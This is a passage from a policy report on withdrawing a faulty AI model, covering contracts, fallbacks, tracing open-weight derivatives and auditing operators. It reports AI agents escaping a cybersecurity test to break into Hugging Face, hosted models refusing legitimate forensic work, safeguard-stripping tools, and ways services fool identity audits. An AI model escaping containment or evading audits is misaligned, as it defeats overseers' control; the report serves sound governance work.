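| AWS, for newer models on Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's exceptions |
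| Databricks | 30 days | If the developer gives less notice, requests may go to a similar model for the remaining days |

None of these periods protects an operator in an emergency. ConductAtlas, a website that catalogues companies' terms, reproduces part of the suspension clause in Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic may suspend the service if providing it is illegal or if one of its own vendors cuts the company off. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses, including lost data and profits.

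Operators may reasonably find this one-sided, but it has a safety benefit, because a developer that owed every customer damages would have a strong motive to wait. O'Brien and colleagues raise the same concern about uptime guarantees, which set the share of time that a service must be available. They recommend an exception for emergencies, so that developers aren't pressured to restore a dangerous model. They also suggest that developers consider refunds or credits and work out the cost before release. That seems a fair compromise, because the operator recovers its fee, the developer can predict the bill, and neither has much to gain by keeping a dangerous model running.

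A contract can also require the operator to prepare. O'Brien and colleagues want safety-critical customers to agree to have a backup plan, and they want developers to group customers so that they can warn the safety-critical ones first. An email and a public announcement are enough for an individual subscriber, but a company that runs a mental health service needs a direct call that explains the problem and the company's options.

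Warning every operator is harder when other companies also host the model. For ordinary retirements, Anthropic emails customers who are actively using the model on its own API, but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves. In an emergency, Arden would need each host to pass on the warning, and the host would need to know which of its customers run something safety-critical.

### Choosing a fallback

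An operator's simplest fallback is another model from the same supplier, and the supplier can sometimes make the switch itself. Databricks redirects requests only when the replacement costs the same and works with customers' existing software, so the replacement is usually a slightly different version of the same model. AWS does not automatically move Bedrock customers to a new model.

Both approaches caused trouble in June. Anyone who selected Fable 5 in the coding assistant from the software company GitLab got an error until GitLab released a fix that removed the model, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), and users then had to choose another model by hand. The coding tool Cursor kept working but misled people. A user, Paul_Harker (2026), complained on Cursor's forum in *I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead* that the menu still showed Fable 5 but requests were going to another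 model, Composer 2.5, without notice. When the user asked the agent why it was not Fable, its answer cited the word "Fable" in a file name. The forum reply said this was a coincidence and conceded that the display was confusing.

A silent switch may only annoy users of a shopping assistant, but it is worse than an error in a tool whose users have learned when to trust it, because they go on trusting answers from a model they have never used. An operator that switches automatically should at least tell its users, and should also decide how to switch back. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) told customers that agents Cosmic had moved to Opus 4.8 would stay there unless the customers changed them.

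A withdrawal could cover all of one developer's models, so a second supplier offers more protection. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, security chief at Dashlane, recommends building systems with swappable models. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggests companies consider a mix that includes older and open-weight models. A downloaded model is a good fallback because no supplier can switch it off.

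The consultancy Thoughtworks is more cautious in *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026), calling automatic switching between developers' models potentially problematic. It emphasizes fallbacks that don't use AI more. For example, if an AI search fails, the product can go back to matching keywords and tell users that the advanced version is offline.

Arden and its customers should practise all of this. Arden could publish a dummy model on every route, withdraw it without warning the hosts' night staff, and time how long each route stays open. An operator could replace Wren's identifier in a test system with a name that doesn't exist and see what breaks. Both exercises take little effort, and they would probably have exposed GitLab's and Cursor's problems before June.

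### One operator's first hour

Suppose a hospital company called Calder uses Wren for three products. A clinical tool reads patients' notes and warns pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations. A coding agent maintains Calder's software. A website chatbot answers questions about appointments and visiting hours. At 2pm, Arden blocks Wren everywhere.

Calder designed its clinical tool to show a large notice when the model fails to answer, because an empty list of warnings would look exactly like a clean result. The pharmacists see the notice at 2:01 and go back to reading the notes themselves and looking up drug combinations in an ordinary database. Arden phones Calder at 2:10 because Calder is on its list of safety-critical customers. Calder has an account with another developer but doesn't connect the tool to that developer's model, because nobody has tested that model on these notes.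 Greenberg Traurig says a new model may also need a fresh review against data-handling rules, promises to customers and industry regulations.

The coding agent was in the middle of changing the appointments database. An engineer suspends its access to Calder's systems, finds the last step it completed, and reverses the unfinished change. The agent can then stay off until the next day and restart on a different model, with an engineer approving each change.

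The chatbot can switch within minutes to a substitute that Calder tested the previous month. The chatbot's mistakes matter less, and visitors can easily check its answers. Calder adds a line to the page saying the assistant has changed, and sends any medical question to the telephone desk.

Meanwhile another engineer searches all of Calder's code, including the test systems, for Wren's name and aliases. At 2:35 the engineer finds an automatic backup connection to Wren through the cloud host. The host has already blocked it, but the engineer removes it and writes down the time.

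### When the fallback is more dangerous

Without Wren, Calder's pharmacists might miss a fatal drug combination that it would have caught. If Arden withdrew Wren because a trick could make it explain how to grow a virus, the withdrawal has made the patients less safe, since nobody on the ward would have asked about viruses. O'Brien and colleagues accept that interruptions could cause deaths in some industries. A substitute model may make more mistakes or have weaker safeguards. The pharmacists may also be out of practice with the manual procedure if they have hardly used it for a year.

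Arden could leave Wren running for a short list of safety-critical customers. This works best when the danger comes from malicious users, provided they can't break into the approved accounts, but it works badly when the fault is in the model. In the hijacked-requests scenario, the essential customers who kept their access still got unrelated answers about 15% of the time. A medication tool that did this would be worse than no tool. Arden therefore has to find out quickly which kind of problem it has. Until it does, the ward is probably better off with a manual procedure that the pharmacists have practised.

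O'Brien and colleagues also point out that limiting an AI's role in the first place can be wiser than relying on a fallback. Their example is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A hospital is a less extreme case, and Calder could measure its own risk by having its pharmacists work one shift a month without the tool while somebody counts the combinations they miss. If they miss many more than usual, Calder should improve the manual procedure or reduce the ward's dependence on Wren. Before anything goes wrong, it should also ask Arden whether the hospital could keep its access in an emergency.

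## Can a withdrawal reach fine-tuned versions and downloaded copies?

Arden could cut off all of Calder's products at once because Calder never held Wren's weights. The software firm that built its clinic tool on the laptop version of Wren-Med has a copy of the weights, so Arden would have to find the firm and persuade or compel it to act. Companies have tried several times to withdraw weights that were already public, but copies have usually survived.

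### When companies pulled open weights

Even a withdrawal within hours can miss downloaded copies. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. They were presumably enthusiasts who download new models as soon as they appear, since hardly anyone could have built a product on WizardLM 2 by then.

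In May 2025, Civitai, a platform for sharing image-generation models, announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people, after payment processors objected to them. Users had been making nonconsensual pornography with such models. Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period, which gave people time to organise, and then deleted at least 50,000 models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter used a list of the deleted models, compiled by two researchers at the University of Zurich, to find more than 5,000 of them, roughly one in ten, on Hugging Face alone. Advance notice helps the operators of a hosted model, but when people can download the weights, it also prompts them to make copies before the withdrawal.

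Some copies survive without anyone defying the developer. Microsoft released its image generator Mage-Flow on July 22, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), but its page for the model later disappeared from Hugging Face. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg offers an unmodified copy saved around July 30. Microsoft's permissive licence allows this, and M-vdBerg promises to remove the copy if the rights holder asks. M-vdBerg doesn't say why the original disappeared, so safety may have had nothing to do with it. If safety was the reason, Microsoft could apparently get this copy taken down by asking.

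Hosts have also removed derivatives, but not consistently. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3 in November, and that other accounts advertised similar models. In July the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. Hugging Face bans models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that. The company did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

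GitHub reached far more copies with a single decision because it records each copy a user makes within the site as a "fork" of the original project. In March 2023 Meta sent a takedown notice over its LLaMA model and alleged that all or most of the forks infringed its rights as much as the parent did. GitHub (2023) applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Its records didn't include copies that people kept elsewhere.

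Meta reportedly also sent a legal notice about derivatives of its later Llama models to Heretic, a project that makes a tool for removing models' built-in refusals. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the project removed its Llama derivatives from every repository it controls. The story is plausible but weakly supported, because Techyon was summarising a Reddit post in the project's name and nothing from Meta confirms it. Even on this account, the removal covered only the project's own repositories.

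*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues accept, though, that ending a service can make a model much less accessible, even if copies survive.

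How much less is unclear, because the cases above don't include counts of the people using a model and its copies before and after the removal. Hugging Face doesn't even track downloads of M-vdBerg's copy.

### Records of parentage

Derivatives are easiest to find when their makers declare the parent model, which uploaders to Hugging Face can do in a field called "base_model". *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used this field to count the derivatives of about 1,500 leading open language models. It excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only repackaged to run on their own machines. Those exclusions are sensible in a study of popularity, but in a recall of Wren they would leave out the laptop version of Wren-Med.

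A larger study, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, combines Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025 with information about each model. It covers 851,000 models, which account for 97.6% of downloads but fewer than half of the 1.88 million models then on the platform. The researchers paid annotators to fill in details about 2,875 of the most popular models that Hugging Face's records often lack, including which model each was derived from. They credited downloads to the original developer by tracing each model back through the models it was derived from until they reached one with no known parent.

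Two of their rules would cause problems in a recall. If a merged model lists several parents, the map includes only the first, so a merge that lists Wren second would not count as Wren's descendant. And if a parent is no longer on the platform, the lineage can't be traced back past its child. If Hugging Face deleted Wren's page, Wren's derivatives could therefore become harder to trace. It would be better to remove only the files and keep the page up, with a warning and the list of known derivatives.

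File hashes help find exact copies that nobody has declared. A hash is a short code calculated from every byte of a file. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, and different files almost certainly have different hashes. Hugging Face could compare the hashes of Wren's files with those of every file on its platform. But compressing or converting a model changes its bytes, and therefore its hash. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, for example, offers Microsoft's model repackaged for another program, including a lower-precision version. A search for the hash of Microsoft's original file would not find that version, although Comfy-Org openly names the original.

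A fuller lineage record would name the model's maker and list every parent, its exact version and what the maker did to it. M-vdBerg's page has part of this, including hashes and Microsoft's original description, but the line for the exact version still contains the template's placeholder text. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that existing standards for software records can't represent the lineage of AI models, because a model may have several parents from different organisations and repeating the same training doesn't give identical weights. Because the weights would differ, an investigator can't check a claimed lineage by retraining the model and comparing hashes, and has to trust the record or test the model itself.

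### How quickly the trail fades

Small gaps in the records compound along a chain of derivatives. Suppose the maker of each derivative records its parent model with probability r. A derivative d steps from Wren can be traced only if all d links are recorded, so tracing finds a share r^d of the derivatives at that distance.

| Share of links on record | One step from Wren | Two steps | Three steps |
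|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

The overall result may be close to the worst figure in the row, because most of a family's members can be distant descendants. If Wren has 100 direct derivatives, each of those has 10 derivatives, and each of those has 10 more, the family has 11,100 members, and 10,000 of them are three steps from Wren. With 90% of links on record, tracing finds 8,190 members, or 74%, and misses 2,910.

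This calculation assumes that the gaps are independent, which they probably aren't. Someone who uploads many models and never fills in the field leaves a gap every time, and a single gap at the first step hides all 111 models on that branch. Hugging Face could estimate the real value of r by sampling models at random, working out their parents by other means, and counting how many uploaders had declared them.

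### Fingerprints

One way to find undeclared derivatives is to look for a fingerprint, a trait that they inherit from Wren. If investigators have the suspected model's files, they can compare its weights with Wren's. If the model is running behind someone else's service, they can send both models the same prompts and compare the answers.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that compares a suspect model's outputs with those of its supposed parent and those of unrelated models. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, since most would complete "the capital of France is" in the same way, so the test checks whether the suspect agrees with the supposed parent more than with the unrelated models. If a suspect matches Wren on 12 of 20 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 10, the difference could easily be luck, but 600 matches against 500 on 1,000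 prompts would be very hard to explain that way.

On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it identified were correct. These are good results for a method that needs no access to the weights, but the models had at most 4 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, has 671 billion.

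Tracing a merged model requires a test that can find more than one parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) starts with a list of candidates and checks whether any is significantly more similar to the suspect model than expected. If so, the method adds that candidate to the set of likely relatives and tests the rest again, stopping when no remaining candidate stands out. The user chooses a confidence level in advance, and the set includes all the true relatives with at least that probability. At 95%, the method could still miss a relative in up to one case in 20. It also can't identify a parent that wasn't on the list, such as a company's unreleased model.

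Fingerprint tests let investigators compare Wren directly with a model five steps away, which avoids the problem of the fading trail. Their main problem is false alarms. On a platform with 2 million models, a test that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models would produce about 20,000 wrong flags. If 1,000 of the models came from Wren and the test found 900 of them, only about 4% of the flagged models would be Wren's. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each wrong flag would need more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

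The benchmark results are consistent with this because benchmarks include plenty of true derivatives, which are rare on a whole platform. Other targets can be rarer still. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that in November 2026 a security researcher scanned more than 3 million repositories on Hugging Face and found five models containing malware. At a 1% error rate, that search would have produced about 6,000 false alarms for each real case.

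Hugging Face could reduce the number of wrong flags by narrowing the search first. If only 50,000 models have an internal structure that could have come from Wren, the same test gives about 490 wrong flags, and roughly two thirds of the flagged models are real derivatives. A second test would remove more wrong flags if its errors differ from the first test's, but both could easily flag the same unrelated model, such as one trained on much of the same text as Wren. A flag is therefore a good reason to check a model's files or write to its uploader, but not to delete the model automatically.

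### Does a derivative inherit the fault?

A model may descend from Wren without having Wren's fault. Much depends on how Wren acquired it.

If Wren contains knowledge from its original training of how to grow a dangerous virus, its derivatives probably have that knowledge too. Fine-tuning Wren on medical records, for example, would not remove it. Casper and colleagues report that models acquire most of their core knowledge during original training, and that removing it later is difficult.

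A fault from a late update may affect only part of the family. For example, anything built on the version of GPT-4o before the update would not have had the problem. In such a case, investigators need to know which version of Wren a model was built on, so a record that reads only "based on Wren" is not enough.

A derivative can be more dangerous than its parent if its safeguards are weaker. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour even when the fine-tuner doesn't intend it, so Wren-Med might answer questions that Wren refuses. Fine-tuning can also introduce a new fault, and withdrawing Wren would then take the model away from thousands of unaffected users because of a problem in one derivative.

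Sometimes the fault is outside the weights. In the malware cases that Gigazine reported, the malicious code was in other parts of the model files. Copying a whole file would pass the malware on, but extracting the weights and training them further might not.

Arden could test whether Wren-Med inherited the fault by collecting 300 prompts that usually trigger it in Wren and giving them to three models: Wren, Wren-Med and a model from another developer. Wren's results would confirm that the prompts trigger the fault, and the outside model's would give a baseline failure rate. If Wren fails on 240 prompts, the outside model on 6 and Wren-Med on 90, then Wren-Med has very likely inherited a milder form of the fault.

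A version that passes all 300 prompts may still have the fault. If Wren-Med failed on 1% of such prompts, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300). Zero failures therefore suggests a failure rate below roughly 1%, and a tool that receives 2,000 such requests a day could still fail up to 20 times a day. Fine-tuning may also have changed which wording triggers the fault, so testers should search for new prompts as well as reusing the old ones. Anyone with the weights can alter them, so testers should also check whether modest further training brings the fault back. Casper and colleagues list tests of this kind among the field's unsolved technical problems.

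If the prompts would enable misuse, Arden can't publish them and would have to run the tests itself or share the prompts with a few trusted hosts. Testing 1,000 derivatives would require 300,000 answers, a manageable amount of computing. Until the results arrive, it seems reasonable to treat compressed copies as faulty, because compression is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Heavily fine-tuned derivatives should be tested before anyone withdraws them permanently.

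### What Arden can still do

The quickest step is delisting, which means taking the model's files down from the site that hosts them. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" when it had 300,000 repositories, and the site has since grown much larger. Delisting prevents new downloads from that site. It also stops some existing programs, because many download the model repeatedly. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the automatic tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, download a small model this way. A company that uses a model heavily is more likely to keep its own copy. Lambert and Brand point out that a very large deployment can run from a single download, and delisting would not affect it.

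Hugging Face has handled some removals in public. When Meta asked it to take down a demonstration page, a staff member, osanseviero, posted the request on that page in *Legal issue(s)* and invited both Meta and the page's owner to respond there. The company also uses *takedown-notices* to publish the notices it receives. This openness protects uploaders from bogus complaints. But if a model can help someone grow a virus, a public debate before removal draws attention to it, so the host should hide the files first and hear objections afterwards.

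Cloud companies can also refuse to run Wren. This is straightforward where the company offers Wren as a ready-made service, but much harder where customers rent bare machines and install what they like, since the cloud company doesn't normally inspect their files. Refusal would also do little to stop people using small models, which they can run on their own computers. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 5 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop, while DeepSeek-R1 takes up more than 330 gigabytes. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads they tracked. Refusal would work better against the largest models, which few people can run at home and which are also likely to be the most dangerous.

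Arden's legal power to recall the model depends on the licence it chose. The MIT licence, which Microsoft used for Mage-Flow, lets people copy, change and share a model, and gives the developer no right to recall it. Meta keeps more control over Llama. Its *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires anyone who distributes a derivative to put "Llama" in its name, which makes derivatives easier to find when distributors comply. If Arden's licence allows termination only when a user breaks the rules, a clinic that has followed them keeps its rights after a safety alarm. Arden could include a right to terminate for safety reasons, but it would have to do so before release.

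Even a strict licence may not carry over to derived versions of a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that licences tend to become more permissive between a parent model and the models derived from it, often in violation of the parent's terms. The clinic software firm may therefore sincerely believe it can use the laptop version of Wren-Med forever. A termination letter will work on a firm with lawyers and a reputation, provided Arden knows where to send it, but it will do little to stop a criminal.

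Warnings cost less than lawsuits and probably reach more people, but Arden has no mailing list. Most models on Hugging Face are available without an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Asking for an email address would let Arden contact at least the people who downloaded the model directly. It would also put off some legitimate users, and the university group's address would not lead Arden to the clinic. A better channel might be the software that people use to run models, which could check a public list of withdrawn models at each start and show a warning when it finds a match. The owner could ignore the warning, but the clinic firm would at least learn that there was a problem.

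A patch gives people a reason to cooperate, because they get a working model in exchange for the faulty one. Arden could fix Wren and publish new weights, but Wren-Med would still be based on the old ones. The university group would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the repaired model, and the hobbyist would then have to compress the result again. If either has lost interest, the repair stops there. The fix itself may also be incomplete, because dangerous knowledge is hard to train out of a model.

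### Weights that need a renewable key

Arden might try to keep control by distributing Wren in encrypted form. The file would run only on a computer with a secure chip, which would unlock the weights after receiving a key from Arden. Each key might last a week. To withdraw Wren, Arden would stop issuing keys. If customers' renewal dates were spread evenly, half the copies would stop within three and a half days and the rest within seven.

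Keys that expire sooner allow a faster withdrawal but make the product less reliable. With a one-hour key, a hospital would lose Wren whenever its internet connection failed for an afternoon, and every customer would lose it if Arden's key server broke or Arden went bankrupt. The scheme also depends on the weights never leaving the secure chip unencrypted. If they leaked even once, Arden could no longer use keys to disable that copy or anything made from it.

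The more basic objection is that these would no longer be open weights in any useful sense. The university group could study or fine-tune Wren on its own machines only in ways that Arden's software allowed. Renewable keys therefore suit a developer that wants to license its model to a bank or a hospital to run on the customer's own computers, when the alternative is a hosted model or an unprotected copy. They don't provide a way to recall a model that anyone may download and change.

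### The case for copies nobody can switch off

Many people want open weights because nobody can take them back. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model in July 2026, after AI agents broke into its systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a cybersecurity test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The leading hosted models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish the investigators' evidence from an attack. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen passwords and attack data on its premises, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

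Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. The company adds that this is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The advice does weigh against a recall system that could disable every copy of a model, including those on defenders' machines. If Z.AI or a government had disabled every copy of GLM-5.2 during the investigation, perhaps over an unrelated alarm, the investigators would have lost the model they were using.

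More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar case in a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seem at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells hosted models and NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run their own.

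Evidence from the same model family also supports Amodei's side. Stokel-Walker reports that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and complied with every harmful request in a separate test after researchers removed its restrictions. An attacker can keep a copy for as long as a defender can, and which of them gains more probably depends on the danger. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it within days, so a model that is good at finding flaws helps both sides. There is no comparably quick fix for a new biological virus, so it is much harder to justify openly releasing a model that helps make one.

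For that second sort of model, the important decision comes before the weights are public. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer offers limited access first and watches for unexpected uses. Arden could host Wren for six months, while it can still switch the model off, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. Researchers and defenders would have to wait, and six months without an alarming discovery would not prove that Wren was safe. But if Arden discovered a fault in the fifth month, it would only need to shut Wren down in the ordinary way.

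## How can anyone check that operators have stopped using a model?

Once Arden has shut Wren down on its own machines, it still depends on hosts and operators to stop using the model, and some may say they have stopped when they haven't. An operator that says it has stopped could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

### Three claims

The easiest claim to check is that a service no longer answers, which outsiders could confirm for themselves with Fable 5.

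A stronger claim is that a particular machine no longer runs the model, even for the host's own staff. Checking this requires access to the machine or a trustworthy report from it.

Technical evidence alone cannot prove the strongest claim, that no copy of the weights exists anywhere. Inspectors could disprove it by finding a copy, but they can only examine particular machines, and a copy could be on a different one. Suppose Wren's weights take up 60 GB. Someone could copy them over a fast office network (10 gigabits per second) in under a minute and store them on a cheap portable drive. If that person encrypted the file first, it would look like random data, and an inspector who found the drive couldn't tell what was on it.

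Inspectors can still make a hidden copy less likely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting the chips in a data centre and comparing its power use with what those chips should draw, which could expose undeclared chips. This check would miss a copy in storage, because storing a copy draws no power. The paper also warns that it may be easy to confirm that a data centre could prevent the theft of chips, but much harder to confirm that it could prevent the theft of weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed to keep weights from being stolen, with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. If Wren had never been outside such a building, it would be much easier to believe that no copy had left, though this would still mean trusting the people who built and guarded it.

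Arden should therefore ask for evidence about specific machines, and treat "we have no other copy" as a promise it can punish someone for breaking. The hospital company Calder never had a copy, so it only needs to show that its products have stopped calling Wren. The cloud host has to account for its servers.

### Declarations and audits

A signed declaration is the easiest evidence to obtain. A useful one lists the products that used Wren, when each stopped, the fallback, any exceptions, and who checked. It shows only that someone was willing to sign it, so how far it can be trusted depends on the consequences of signing a false one.

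With some sellers, Arden would have nobody to hold to a promise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models without disclosing where they get it. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the study came out.

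An auditor can check a declaration by inspecting machines, but a small sample can easily miss a small violation. Suppose a host has 500 servers and five still run Wren. An auditor who inspects 50 at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one, and would have to inspect about 225 for a 95% chance. Four separate random samples of 50 would raise the chance from 41% to 88%, provided the host can't find out which servers will be inspected next.

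Even a 41% chance of detection may deter a company with a lot to lose. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on the idea that cheating is no longer worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain. The threat of detection works on a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but hardly at all on an anonymous reseller.

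The auditor also needs a complete list of servers to sample from, and the host supplies that list. Purchase records and power bills can reveal servers missing from it. Employees can too, and they may know about a copy of the model that no scan would find. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes personnel among its six layers of evidence, alongside chip features and monitoring devices.

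### Logs and bills

Arden can compare the usage records Calder exports, broken down by model and key, with the supplier's export of what it billed Calder for. Both should fall to zero at about the same time. If Calder's log ends at 2pm but the supplier billed it for 300 requests that evening, Calder probably has a forgotten program still using the model.

Checking logs works well against mistakes, but less well against a host that controls both the model and the log. A log records a model's name, but a host can run Wren under another name. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the monitoring data that AI services collect focuses on delays and error rates, and doesn't reveal why a model's behaviour has changed. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores how to tell from timing and memory measurements that a GPU (the type of chip that runs most large models) is busy,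 even if its owner is uncooperative, but a busy GPU could be running a permitted model.

Operators also delete logs over time. Full recordings of network traffic are so bulky that a US government rule, rescinded in May 2026, required agencies to keep them for only 72 hours even at its highest logging tier, as Cankaya notes. When it announces the withdrawal, Arden should ask operators to stop deleting logs.

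Cankaya proposes a way to stop a host from rewriting its records. A small device on the network cable calculates hashes of everything that passes and gives the inspector only the hashes, while the host keeps the data. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching data inside a sealed computer system that reveals only whether the rules were followed. Altered data would not match its hash. Stock exchanges already record traffic for audits with similar equipment, and Deutsche Börse uses 60 such devices in Frankfurt. But someone has to install the devices before the incident, and Cankaya designed the system for treaties between rival states, so it would be excessive for a hospital.

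### Questioning the service

An outsider with no access to the machines can still compare a service's answers with a known model's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, several times each, since a model rarely gives the same answer twice. The test then counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or word fragment, and combines three averages:

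difference = (similarity within the reference's answers) + (similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

If answers match in an average of 12 positions, both within each set and between the two sets, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0, as it should be for identical models. If the average between the sets is only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain a difference of 6, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often a difference at least that large appears.

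With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of compressed or watermarked versions, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. It flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag shows only that the service differs in some way from Meta's published weights. The difference could be in the model, its compression or its settings. But in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test detected fewer than 20% of compressed versions of smaller models.

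Gao's test was designed to catch a company that sells one model and serves another. After a withdrawal, the concern is that an operator is still serving Wren under another name. Comparing the service with Wren is a weak check, because a lightly fine-tuned Wren would differ from the original and the operator would appear to have complied. The fingerprint tests used to trace derivatives suit that problem better. A more informative comparison is between the service and the fallback that the operator says it now uses. If all the answers fit the fallback, Wren isn't producing them.

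An operator might also send only some requests to Wren. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for such mixtures. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the declared model had written it. It then adjusts for settings that affect the whole batch, such as how much randomness the operator allows, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. The researchers mixed 143,955 real answers to imitate services that secretly send some requests to another model.

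On 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Two earlier tests, including an adapted version of Gao's, detected none of the 10% mixtures under the same calibration. But when one older model was reached through its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the new test missed it at 10% and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

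That exception matters because the secret model was the previous version of the declared one. Operators often switch to a close relative of the withdrawn model, as many did from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so the test's hardest case may be common after a withdrawal. The auditor also needs the declared model's weights. If that model is closed, its developer would have to run the test, or the auditor could use Gao's method with answers bought directly from the developer.

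Asking the service "Which model are you?" is much less reliable. Cai and colleagues made several models misstate their identity by adding one line to their instructions. They also warn that a dishonest provider could recognise known test questions and send only those to the right model, so auditors should use prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and keep changing them. Zhang and colleagues add that a service that passes a test one day could be running a different model the next.

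An advertisement for Wren also doesn't prove that the seller has it. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model listings from three of the shadow services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check of the model they named. On a set of medical questions, the real Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right, while the versions sold under its name got about 37%. If Arden finds a reseller still offering Wren a week after the withdrawal, the reseller may be passing off another model as Wren.

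### Repeating the calculation

With more cooperation from the host, an inspector can check individual answers, for example with the method described in *DiFR* (2025). A model's choice of words depends partly on random numbers generated from a starting number, the "seed". An inspector who knows the seed can run the declared model on the same prompt and should get almost exactly the same answer. This check is stronger than comparing the general style of many answers because the inspector can predict each one.

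The inspector could also ask for a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer. Such proofs used to be very slow to generate. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one result from a small image model. *Sable* (2026) generates them for a language model with about 33 GiB of weights, using a single GPU. A proof covering 16,384 tokens (word fragments) needs 72 GiB of the GPU's memory and 174 GiB of the host computer's.

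Both methods cover only the answers that the host submits. A host could prove that its fallback wrote all of those answers while still running Wren elsewhere.

### Signed reports from the hardware

Attestation lets a machine produce a report about itself that its owner can't easily fake. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on current AI servers. When the server starts a protected program, the processor calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU signs a similar report about its own configuration. A remote inspector checks both signatures and compares the hash with a list of approved software. The inspector should also send a new random number for the report to include, so that the owner can't reuse an old report.

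The weights need a hash as well, because the host may load them after the software starts. *MGX* (2020) proposed an AI chip that reports one, and *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system for attesting to properties of large models on recent Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Arden should ask for a list of permitted hashes and question any hash that isn't on it, because an altered copy of Wren would have a different hash.

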